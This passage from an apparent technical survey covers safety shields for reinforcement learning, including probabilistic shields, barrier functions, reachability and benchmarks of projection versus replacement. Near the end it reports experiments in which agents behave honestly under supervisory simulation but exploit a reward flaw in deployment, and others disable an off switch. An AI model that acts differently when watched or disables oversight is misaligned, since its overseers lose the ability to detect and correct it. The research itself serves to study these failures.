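The proof extends to other limits if some runs end before reaching either side. For ν = 0.1, the start can lead to the left and right sides with probability 0.05 each, directly to the crash with probability 0.05, and to the safe end with probability 0.85. Continuing on only one side then gives a total risk of 0.1, and continuing on both gives 0.15.

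Whether a policy is safe depends on what it would do on every possible path, but the shield observes only one. More computing time would not help, because a run that went left contains no information about what the agent would have done on the right.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the paths it does not observe. Heck and colleagues define one shield that assumes the best about those paths and another that assumes the worst. Both receive the agent's probability distribution over actions, rather than just the action it draws, and keep a running total along the path.

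The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible everywhere else. At each step k, it adds the extra risk of the agent's distribution d_k, weighted by the probability of reaching that point on the path:

incurred risk = sum over k of Pr(path up to k) · [Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)]

It accepts the agent's choices as long as this total is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

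The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as dangerously as possible everywhere else. V_max and Q_max are the highest failure probabilities, defined in the same way as the lowest ones, and the shield adds up how far the agent has stayed below them:

incurred safety = sum over k of Pr(path up to k) · [V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)]

It accepts a choice only if this total is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. When either shield rejects a choice, it keeps only the safest actions in the distribution.

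Heck and colleagues work through an example with three states in a row and a risk limit of 0.2. In s₀ and s₁, the agent can choose between a cautious action with no immediate risk and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. In s₂, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. The lowest possible total risk is therefore 0.1, and the highest is 0.271. In s₀, the agent gives each action a probability of 0.5.

The optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent will be cautious in s₁. The total risk is then 0.19 after the risky action in s₀ and 0.1 after the cautious one, which averages 0.145. This is 0.045 above the minimum, which is within the allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield accepts the choice.

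The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent will take the risky action in s₁. The total risk is then 0.271 after the risky action in s₀ and 0.19 after the cautious one, for an average of 0.2305. This average is 0.0405 below the maximum, but the shield requires it to be at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 below, so it rejects the choice and makes the agent take the cautious action.

Suppose the agent always takes the risky action in s₁. Both shields permit this, but only the pessimistic one keeps the total risk within the limit. The pessimistic shield now permits the action because the cautious first step brought the incurred safety to 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, and the total risk is 0.19. Under the optimistic shield, the running total rises to 0.0855 if the agent took the risky action in s₀ and to 0.09 if it took the cautious one. Both are below 0.1, but the policy as a whole fails with probability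 0.2305.

The pessimistic shield is always safe but may block safe policies. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the agent's choices on the observed path are consistent with some safe policy. In the five-state example, it would allow the policy that always crashes, because going left and going right each account for a risk of only 0.5.

### Saturated shields

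The pessimistic shield restricts the agent more than safety requires. In the five-state example, it forbids "go" on both the left and the right, although a shield could safely permit it on one side. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. One saturated shield permits "go" only on the left, and another only on the right. Others divide the risk, for example by permitting "go" with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. None of these is more permissive than the rest, so designers have to choose which behaviour to keep.

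The researchers prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP, but they have no general algorithm for computing one directly. They approach it gradually, using a record of the agent's choices:

- Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
- Take one recorded choice, together with the path that led to it, and add it to what the shield permits.
- Compute the highest failure probability of any policy that the enlarged shield would let through.
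- Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν. Otherwise, discard it and try the next choice.

The order matters, because an unimportant choice added early can use up risk that a more useful one would need later.

Designers can build the shield from a log before deployment ("offline") or extend it while the agent runs ("online"). An online shield may change only between episodes. If it changed at every step in the five-state example, it would begin to allow "go" on whichever side the agent had just moved to, in time for the agent to take that action. The agent would always crash, even though every shield along the way would be safe.

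### Experiments with the new shields

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. For each model, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that preferred safe choices and an agent that acted at random. They compared the shields at three limits per model, over episodes of 50 steps.

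The table shows the results for the greedy agent in the smaller drone task. Without a shield, this agent failed with probability 0.240. Each cell gives the probability of failure with a shield, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The classical shield permits only the safest actions. The additive δ-shield limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount instead of a factor.

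| Limit | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.001; 21.1% | 0.009; 21.4% | 0.010; 21.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.001; 21.1% | 0.049; 25.4% | 0.050; 25.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% |

At the two lower limits, the additive δ-shield blocked nearly as much as the classical one. At the limit of 0.2, it blocked nothing, and the drone exceeded the limit. The shield did worse in the power-management task. With the greedy agent, it allowed every choice at all three limits, and the agent failed with probability 0.479 even where the limit was 0.01. The original δ-shield, which uses a factor, permitted no risk in any task, because each had a policy with no risk.

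The offline and online shields stayed within the limit throughout and were usually the most permissive of those that did. There were exceptions at the limit of 0.2. With the timid drone agent, for example, the additive δ-shield allowed every choice and the failure probability was still only 0.014, while the offline shield allowed 85.5 per cent of choices. The pessimistic shield was safe but too conservative, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

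The new shields need more data and computing time. The researchers built each offline shield from a million of the agent's steps, although in most tasks 40,000 were enough to get close to the best result. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 queries a second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical one. A version that uses only the current state, not the path to it, sometimes learned faster, especially in the power-management task, but it was often much more restrictive. All of the shields rely on the designers knowing the exact probabilities in the model.

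### Shields with a risk budget

Another line of work seems to contradict the impossibility theorem. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, presents a shield for MDPs whose safety-relevant probabilities are known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues extend the approach to probabilities estimated from data. They prove that their shield is "sound and optimal", meaning it guarantees safety and still lets the agent earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

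Both results can be true because the two frameworks define the agent's output differently. Heck and colleagues have the agent give the shield only a distribution over actions, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require it to specify how it will divide the permitted risk among the possible next states.

The shield keeps a violation budget y, which starts at the limit p for the whole run. With each action a, the agent proposes a budget v(s') for every possible next state s'. When the probabilities are known and the agent picks a single action and a single set of budgets, the shield accepts them if

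sum over s' of T(s, a, s') · v(s') ≤ y

No state may receive a budget below its minimum risk, and a failed state always has a budget of 1. After the move, y becomes the budget of the state the agent reached. The expected budget never rises, so the probability of ending in a failed state cannot exceed p.

In the five-state example, the starting budget is 0.5. An agent that will go on the left and stop on the right declares budgets of 1 and 0. These average 0.5, so the shield accepts them. The agent may then go if chance takes it left, but not if chance takes it right, where its budget is 0. An agent that will go on both sides would have to declare 1 and 1. These average 1, which is over the budget, so the shield rejects them at the start. The declared budgets give the shield information about the path not taken, which the theorem shows it otherwise lacks.

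The budget also keeps risk from building up when the agent chooses B repeatedly. If the agent starts with a budget of 0.1 and takes B, the failed state uses up 0.1 × 1 and leaves 0 for the state in which nothing went wrong. From then on, the shield permits only A.

"Optimal" also differs in meaning from "maximally permissive". Heck and colleagues require the shield to leave every safe policy unchanged. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require that, for every safe policy, some policy that follows the shield's rules earns at least as much reward, or almost as much if the bound on minimum risk is not exact. Their shield may still block actions of a safe policy that declares the wrong budgets. For example, an agent that goes on the left and stops on the right but declares 0.5 for each side cannot go when it reaches the left.

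The 2026 paper gives the full definitions of the declared budgets and says the 2025 paper inspired its construction. Heck and colleagues also say that the method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains policies that account for their own safety budget.

Designers cannot simply attach such a shield to a finished policy that outputs only actions, because something must also choose the budgets. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose them with a heuristic. Their theorem guarantees that a good policy exists within the shield's rules, but it does not guarantee that training will find it. The shields of Heck and colleagues work with an agent that outputs only actions, but they block some safe policies.

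### MiniGridSafe

The most accessible tools still check each action separately. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) argue that researchers have rarely used shields because connecting them to ordinary learning software took expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. Their Python library, TEMPESTPY, computes a shield from a model and applies it during training. Their MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents, generates the model automatically.

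In one of their tests, an agent beside a cliff has to cross slippery tiles to reach a goal without falling into lava. On each tile, it has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. The researchers trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged five runs for each.

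Both shields kept the agent away from the lava, at a distance that depended on the threshold. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but kept falling in throughout training.

Like those in the drone demonstration, the thresholds in this test apply to each decision separately and don't limit the total risk. Pranger and Könighofer define an action's risk as the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. Their property has no time limit, but the shield still compares risk with the threshold anew at every step. If each of 20 decisions carried a 0.01 risk of falling in immediately, the total risk would be about 0.18. At 0.001 per decision, it would be about 0.02. When no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones, so even a single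 decision can exceed the threshold. The few falls during training are therefore consistent with the shield working as defined.

In a second test, an opponent patrols the grid and the agent must reach a goal without being caught. The shield treated the opponent as an adversary and used a threshold of 0, so it permitted no risk that could accumulate. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to do so effectively.

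Both tests used models that matched their simulators by construction. For other environments, users have to write the model themselves. The software also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

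## Pendulum and quadrotor: masking, replacement and projection compared

The shields for the water tank and the drone start from a finite list of states. A pendulum's angle or a quadrotor's speed can take any value within a range, so a computer can't check the states one by one. Designers have to describe the safe set with a formula or approximate it with a geometric shape, and do the same for the safe actions.

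A maximally permissive shield is often unattainable for systems with continuous motion. Könighofer and colleagues point out that many verification problems for these systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, and that the same holds for maximally permissive enforcement. Designers either keep to simple dynamics or accept a shield that also blocks some safe actions.

### A cart and a wall

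A cart is 5 m from a wall and rolls towards it at 4 m/s. It can speed up or brake at up to 2 m/s², and the agent picks a new acceleration every 0.5 s. At speed v, the cart needs v²/(2·2) = v²/4 metres to stop, so it is safe if this is at most the remaining distance d. Here it needs 4 m, which leaves 1 m to spare.

The agent proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s². Half a second later, the cart would be 2.75 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. It would need 6.25 m to stop, so the shield rejects the proposal.

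With an acceleration of a, the next speed is 4 + 0.5a and the next distance is 3 − 0.125a. The action is safe if

(4 + 0.5a)²/4 ≤ 3 − 0.125a

This holds for every a from −2 to about −0.94. The three interventions use this range differently:

- Projection executes −0.94, the safe action nearest to +2.
- Replacement with full braking executes −2.
- Masking lets the agent choose only between −2 and −0.94.

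The choice also affects which actions are safe at the next step. After projection, the cart is 3.12 m from the wall and needs exactly 3.12 m to stop, so full braking is the only safe action until it comes to rest at the wall. After one step of full braking instead, the cart still has 1 m to spare, and the agent can choose any action from −2 to −0.60.

Masking is harder here than with a finite menu, where the shield simply deletes entries. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no earlier method for continuous actions, so they proposed squeezing the agent's whole range into the safe one:

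ã = (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ)/(max A − min A) + min A_φ

A is the full range of actions and A_φ is the safe range. On the cart, −2 stays −2, 0 becomes −1.47 and +2 becomes −0.94. But the paper's method requires both ranges to be boxes (a separate interval for each control) with the same centre. The cart does not meet this condition, because its full range is centred on 0 and its safe range on −1.47. If the safe actions form another shape, the box has to fit inside it, and the agent loses the safe actions outside the box.

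### Control barrier functions

Engineers have several ways to compute the check itself. A control barrier function h(s) is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the cart, h = d − v²/4 works, and its current value is 1. The shield permits an action if

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

The designers choose γ between 0 and 1 (it is unrelated to the discount factor). If h is nonnegative now, the condition keeps it nonnegative at the next step. By induction, h stays nonnegative if the condition holds at every step.

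γ limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. With γ = 1, the cart only has to stay inside the set, so the limit is −0.94 as before. With γ = 0.5, it may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step, and the limit falls to −1.45. With γ = 0, it may not lose any margin, and only full braking is allowed.

At each step, the shield chooses the action a that minimises (a − proposed a)², subject to the condition on h. Control engineers often write the condition in continuous time, for systems of the form ds/dt = m(s) + b(s)·a. The simplest version requires that h fall no faster than α·h per second, for some positive α. For the cart, this becomes −4 − 2a ≥ −α. The action appears only linearly in the condition, so the optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The discrete version suits the cart better, because the cart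 holds each acceleration for half a second.

The hard part is finding h, because every state with h ≥ 0 must have an action that satisfies the condition and that the machine can carry out. Distance alone would fail as a barrier for the cart because it ignores speed. Krasowski and colleagues note that a barrier is especially hard to find when obstacles move.

One shortcut is to use a linear function, which is easy to compute. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method of this kind and warn that its barriers have to be overly conservative to be safe. A linear barrier for the cart would have the form h = d − kv. To remain valid at every speed up to 4 m/s, it must have k ≥ 1.75. It then requires 7 m of clearance at 4 m/s, although 4 m would be enough, so a cart moving at that speed 5 m from the wall would count as unsafe.

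### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

With Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, designers compute the largest safe set instead of guessing a barrier. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a filter first solves an equation for this set and then keeps the agent from leaving it.

Let l(s) be the present safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, and let V(s) be the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent acts as safely as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. In discrete time,

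V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions a of [ min over disturbances of V(s') ] }

The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or positive. The recursion resembles the one for the drone, except that it tracks the worst case instead of a probability. For the cart, the safest course is full braking, which stops it 1 m from the wall, so V is 1, the same as the value of the barrier function.

The cart is simple enough for V to have a formula. For most systems, a computer has to store V on a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the cart, with two state variables, needs 10,000 grid points, and a quadrotor with six needs a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables.

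Neural networks that approximate V have since relaxed this limit. Oh and colleagues list applications to walking robots, robotic manipulation, air traffic control and car racing. However, an error in the network can give an unsafe state the sign of a safe one, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

V also provides a replacement action, the one that leads furthest from danger. Krasowski and colleagues describe a framework by Fisac and colleagues (2019) in which the agent acts freely inside the safe set, and this action replaces the agent's at the edge. Fisac and colleagues argued that replacement performs better than projection in uncertain real environments because it moves the system away from the edge.

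### Reachable sets and zonotopes

A third way is to compute a region containing every state that could follow an action and check whether the whole region lies inside the safe set. Like a conformant model, the region may include states that could not occur, but it never leaves out a possible one.

The region is often a zonotope, the set of points reached by starting at a centre c and adding several vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any weight between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Zonotopes are convenient because linear motion turns one zonotope into another, and a bounded disturbance only adds generators.

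If the safe set has flat sides, it can be written as a list of inequalities Cs ≤ q. With the generators as the columns of a matrix G, the zonotope fits inside exactly when

C·c + |C·G|·1 ≤ q

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Each inequality must hold at the centre with enough room for the furthest point of the region in that direction.

To use this check on the cart, replace the curve v²/4 with straight edges between whole-number speeds. Between 3 and 4 m/s, the edge is 1.75v − d ≤ 3. An acceleration of a gives a left-hand side of 4 + a, so the limit is −1 instead of −0.94. Now suppose that the real acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.2 m/s². The region becomes a short line, which adds 0.2 to the left-hand side and lowers the limit to −1.2. (A complete calculation would also shrink the safe set, because the brakes might deliver only 1.8 m/s².)

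For most set shapes, the computation this method requires grows polynomially with the number of state variables, but unlike Hamilton-Jacobi methods, it cannot handle arbitrary shapes. Predictive filters, another common design, check an action by planning or simulating a way back to safety.

### A safety layer learned from data

All of these methods need a model of how the system moves. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tried to do without one. They were thinking of systems such as data-centre cooling, where operators have logs of past behaviour but no exact equations. Their method requires several measured quantities c_i, such as a temperature, to stay at or below limits C_i.

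They assume that the next value of each quantity depends linearly on the action:

c_i(next) ≈ c_i(now) + g_i(s)ᵀa

A neural network takes the state s and outputs g_i(s), which is how sensitive the quantity is to each part of the action. It learns from single recorded steps by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Any controller can generate these steps, and Dalal and colleagues used purely random actions.

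The safety layer sits on top of the policy and projects its action μ onto the nearest one that satisfies the predicted limits. With linear constraints, the answer takes a few arithmetic operations:

λ_i = max{ 0, (g_iᵀμ + c_i − C_i) / (g_iᵀg_i) }

a* = μ − λ_j · g_j, where j is the constraint with the largest λ

If no limit is at risk of being violated, every λ is 0 and the action stays unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves the action straight back to the boundary of the limit at risk.

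The formula gives the nearest safe action only if some action satisfies all the limits at once and at most one limit forces a correction. Dalal and colleagues consider the second condition reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest. For limits that interact, they suggest merging them into one quantity, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls, but they tried this only in rudimentary experiments. The formula also sets no limits on the action itself, so its result can require more braking than the machine has.

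Even then, the action is safe only if the learned model is accurate. In the cart example, c = v²/4 − d must not exceed 0 and is currently −1. If the cart coasts for half a second, c rises to 1, but the model multiplies g by the action, so it predicts no change for an action of 0. Each extra 1 m/s² adds about 1.125 to c. Using that value for g, the formula corrects the proposed +2 to about +0.89, and the cart still accelerates towards the wall. Adding a constant for the coasting would give −0.89, but c would still exceed its limit by 5 cm because its relationship to the action is slightly curved.

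Dalal and colleagues knew that inertia was a problem and made the limits stricter to compensate. At 4 m/s, the cart would need about 2 m of slack with their original model. In their simulated tasks, where an object had to keep away from the boundaries of a region, they set a small positive minimum distance for this reason. They collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, trained the model once and then trained the agent. They report that the agent never violated a limit during training and learned faster than without the layer. This result is experimental and has no proof. Krasowski and colleagues classify the method as one that may occasionally miss an unsafe action, rather than as provably safe.

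### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues also ran the first experiments to compare masking, replacement and projection on the same tasks, in a paper they revised in 2023. They used two simulated tasks:

- An agent had to keep an inverted pendulum upright by applying torque. The state consists of the angle and its rate of change.
- An agent had to hold a quadrotor at a fixed point. The craft moved in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two controls, and random disturbances of up to 0.1 in each direction acted on its acceleration.

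They trained five algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, and a continuous and a discrete version of PPO. DQN and discrete PPO choose from a finite set of actions, while the others output continuous values. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

The safety check was the same throughout, so differences in the results come from the interventions and the algorithms. Before training, the researchers computed a safe set that allows for every disturbance within the bounds. At each step, the shield enclosed all possible next states in a zonotope and used the inequality above to test whether the zonotope lay inside this set. Converting the set into inequalities takes too much computation for systems with many more variables, which is one reason the tasks are small.

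No shielded agent broke the safety rule in either task. On the quadrotor, unshielded agents broke it during training, and those using TD3, SAC and continuous PPO still had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 afterwards. But unshielded discrete PPO had no violations in the final test and earned a reward of −0.11, as good as its best shielded version.

The table gives results for trained quadrotor agents over 30 episodes. Each cell shows the average reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. "Replacement" here means the shield substituted a random safe action. "Penalty" means the agent also lost reward during training whenever it proposed an unsafe action.

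| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39; 23% | −0.28; 10% | −0.31; 47% | −0.33; 44% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13; 2% | −0.11; 0% | −0.34; 46% | −0.24; 2% |
| TD3 | −0.19; 12% | −0.21; 13% | −0.25; 26% | −0.22; 26% |
| DQN | −0.05; 0% | −0.06; 0% | −0.09; 12% | −0.05; 0% |
| SAC | −0.15; 5% | −0.15; 5% | −0.20; 52% | −0.19; 49% |

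Without a penalty, replacement earned more than projection with four of the five algorithms and intervened in about 8 per cent of steps on average, compared with 37 per cent for projection. Masking earned −0.16 with TD3, better than any other entry in that row, but −0.43 with continuous PPO, worse than any other entry in its row. Krasowski and colleagues' intervention rate for masking is based on the size of the safe action set, so it can't be compared with the others.

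On the pendulum, the choice hardly mattered. Most agents earned between −0.06 and −0.15 and ended up needing no interventions.

### Why replacement did better

Krasowski and colleagues' explanation is that projection puts the system on the edge of what is safe, as in the cart example, so few safe actions are left at the next step. If the agent proposes several unsafe actions in a row, the set of safe actions quickly becomes very small. A random safe action usually leaves more safe actions to choose from at the next step.

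The interventions also change what the agent explores. Suppose an untrained agent picks the cart's acceleration uniformly at random from −2 to +2. About 73 per cent of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes all of these to −0.94, so the agent gets little experience of the rest of the safe range. Full braking changes them all to −2, while random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range.

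With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the shield needed a fallback. From their experience, Krasowski and colleagues do not recommend projection unless a designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on. They suggest that future versions aim for a point slightly inside the safe set instead of on its edge.

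Another form of replacement uses a failsafe controller, the counterpart of the cart's full braking. Without a penalty, it earned less reward than random replacement with every algorithm except continuous PPO. It was among the best methods when a penalty was added, and it was simple to build.

### Penalising interventions

When the shield overrides an action, the designers have to decide what the agent learns from. Krasowski and colleagues compared four options: the proposed action with the reward that followed, the proposed action with that reward and a penalty for the intervention, the executed action with its reward, and the second and third together. Averaged over the five algorithms, the second option gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and even a constant penalty helped.

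The penalty's effect varied a good deal around this average. In the table, it made the largest difference to the two versions of PPO. It slightly lowered the reward for replacement with TD3 and DQN, and for projection with continuous PPO. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For replacement with discrete PPO, for example, the penalty raised the reward by 0.02, while the standard deviation without it was 0.16.

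Learning from the executed action harmed PPO in particular, because PPO assumes that its training data come from its own current policy. On the quadrotor, continuous PPO with random replacement needed the shield in 86 per cent of steps when it learned from the executed action. The same effect caused the two clear failures on the pendulum, where projection with PPO scored −1.14 in one version and −0.52 in the other.

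### How far two small tasks carry

Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to transfer to real systems, because engineers often verify a complex machine using a simpler model with an added disturbance. That is a good reason to think the safety check would transfer. It is weaker evidence about which intervention helps an agent learn, since that also depends on the task.

The pendulum and quadrotor tasks both place the target in the middle of the safe set, so an override that moves the system away from the edge also moves it towards the target. If the cart's task were to park as close to the wall as possible, full braking would leave it 1 m short, while projection would bring it right up to the wall.

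The other comparisons in their survey do not give a consistent ranking either. In energy management, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that a failsafe controller worked better than random replacement. In a driving task, Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang (2022) found masking worse at reaching the goal, but her masked agent could choose from only three actions.

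Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, tested only projection, but on a wider range of tasks. Besides a pendulum and a quadrotor, they used a navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, and a heating task, where the agent had to balance indoor temperature against the cost of electricity. They trained each configuration seven times.

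Their penalty grows with the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 1, the cart's agent would lose about 8.6 for proposing +2 and 0.9 for proposing 0, so this penalty, unlike a constant one, indicates which proposal was closer to being safe. With A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution, the penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and the quadrotor and helped a little with heating. It slightly lowered performance in navigation, where the best actions lie near the edge of the safe set. With TD3, a heavy penalty made the pendulum results much worse. Markgraf and colleagues' main comparison shows only the best of four weights for each method, so a designer who has to guess the weight should expect worse results. They also cite quadrotor hardware experiments by Bejarano and colleagues (2025) that confirmed the advantage of proportional penalties.

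They also compared two ways of connecting the projection to the agent. It can be part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or the last layer of the policy, as in Dalal and colleagues' design, so that policy updates account for the correction. The best achievable reward is the same, and with A2C the two versions learn identically. With TD3, the environment version did better on every task except the pendulum, because different proposed actions can lead to the same executed action, and the policy version suffers more from this loss of information. After the researchers added terms to counter the loss, the policy version matched or beat the environment version with penalties on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

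## Safety Gymnasium: what overriding does to learning

A shield keeps the system safe however badly the agent learns. How well the agent learns its task under a shield depends partly on what the training software records when the shield overrides an action.

### What the agent records after an override

As in the pendulum and quadrotor benchmark, the software can record the proposed action with a penalty, the proposed action without one, or the executed action. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares the same three options, using "run-time assurance" as another name for shielding. The cart example, in which the agent proposes +2 m/s² and the shield executes −0.94 m/s², shows most clearly what the agent learns from each option.

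- **Proposed action.** The software stores +2 with the reward that followed. The agent learns that +2 is as good as −0.94 here, because both have the same result. It has no reason to stop proposing +2, and would hit the wall without the shield.
- **Proposed action with a penalty.** The software stores +2 with a lower reward, so the agent learns to avoid proposals that the shield rejects.
- **Executed action.** The software stores −0.94. The agent learns what −0.94 leads to, but nothing about +2.

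Hamilton and colleagues also describe a fourth option, which they left for future work. The software would store the executed action with its real outcome and the rejected action with an estimated outcome. The agent would then learn about unsafe actions without taking them, but this requires a model that predicts the rewards of those actions.

In principle, a penalty doesn't have to reduce the agent's task reward. A policy that proposes the actions the shield would have executed earns the same reward and incurs no penalty. With the penalty, an optimal policy avoids overrides, so a perfectly trained agent would no longer need the shield. But an agent in training tries random variations on its preferred action. Near the edge of the safe set, some of these variations trigger the penalty, so the agent may learn to stay further from the edge than it needs to.

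### Switching the shield off after training

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether trained agents still needed the shield. They trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds per configuration, and tested each agent 100 times with and without the shield. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The other two were to dock one spacecraft with another, in two dimensions or in three. The docking shield enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft got closer, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres.

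The table shows how often agents succeeded after training with PPO and a shield that switches to a backup controller. In all runs, the software recorded the action the agent proposed.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
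| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, many agents came to depend on the shield. Without it, the average return of agents trained without a penalty, which includes deductions for excessive speed, fell from 2.02 to −22.39. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. Dependence also varied with the random seed and was more common with PPO than with SAC.

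Agents trained without a shield, but penalised for actual violations, were consistently among the best when tested without a shield. If crashes in a simulator do no harm and the final system will run without a shield, these results give little reason to train with one. If training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a shield and penalising the agent when the shield intervenes.

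They also found that switching to a backup controller produced better agents than making the smallest possible correction. They attribute this to the backup controller stepping in only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore and gives it more varied data.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a related test, in which the agent chooses both a control input and how long to wait before the next one. The researchers disabled the override and its penalty for a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The average interval between control updates, which the agent was supposed to lengthen, fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. A measure of how far the system strayed from its target doubled for the cart-pole and tripled for the quadrotor. Because the researchers removed the override and the penalty together, the results don't show the effect of each.

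### Which algorithms take overrides into account

Recording the executed action can make an agent ignore overrides altogether. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses this with the modified-action MDP, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the usual MDP. This function gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a|s). The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

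Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), the long-term reward expected after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · (value of the next state)

In Langlois and Everitt's versions, a is always the executed action. The algorithms differ in how they value the next state:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest Q of any action there, even if an override would prevent that action.
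- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the Q of an action drawn from the agent's policy.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the Q of the action that the system actually executes next.

They also consider evolution strategies, which have no Q. These try variants of the whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for an environment without overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action, and in some environments it has no stable solution. Evolution strategies account for every override that affects the total reward.

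In the main test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and the reward has a flaw it can exploit. In simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. For real, doing the task honestly earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

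The results were the same in all 100 training runs:

- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The supervisor caught them each time.
- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw for a reward of 1.
- The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and then exploited the flaw in the real task for a reward of 3.

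Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably the most desirable, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

In a second test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. But ignoring changes to its actions harms an agent when those changes come from damage. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it.

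Designers can sometimes choose how an algorithm treats an override. If the software records the proposed action, even Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment and learns to account for it. This works only if the override depends only on the state and the proposed action.

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A strict shield prevents this by blocking every unsafe action. If the software records only executed actions, a simple Q-learning agent never updates its estimates for blocked ones. If the estimate for a blocked action starts too high, the agent will keep proposing that action.

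### The filtered-MDP theorem

Oh and colleagues record the proposed action and treat the shield as part of the environment. They write the shield as a function φ(s, a) that returns the action to execute. They call it perfect if it always returns an action that keeps the system in the largest safe set and never changes a proposed action that already does.

The agent then learns in a "filtered MDP". Its reward for proposing a in state s is r(s, φ(s, a)), and the next state follows from φ(s, a) in the same way. The theorem has three parts:

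- The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the filtered one.
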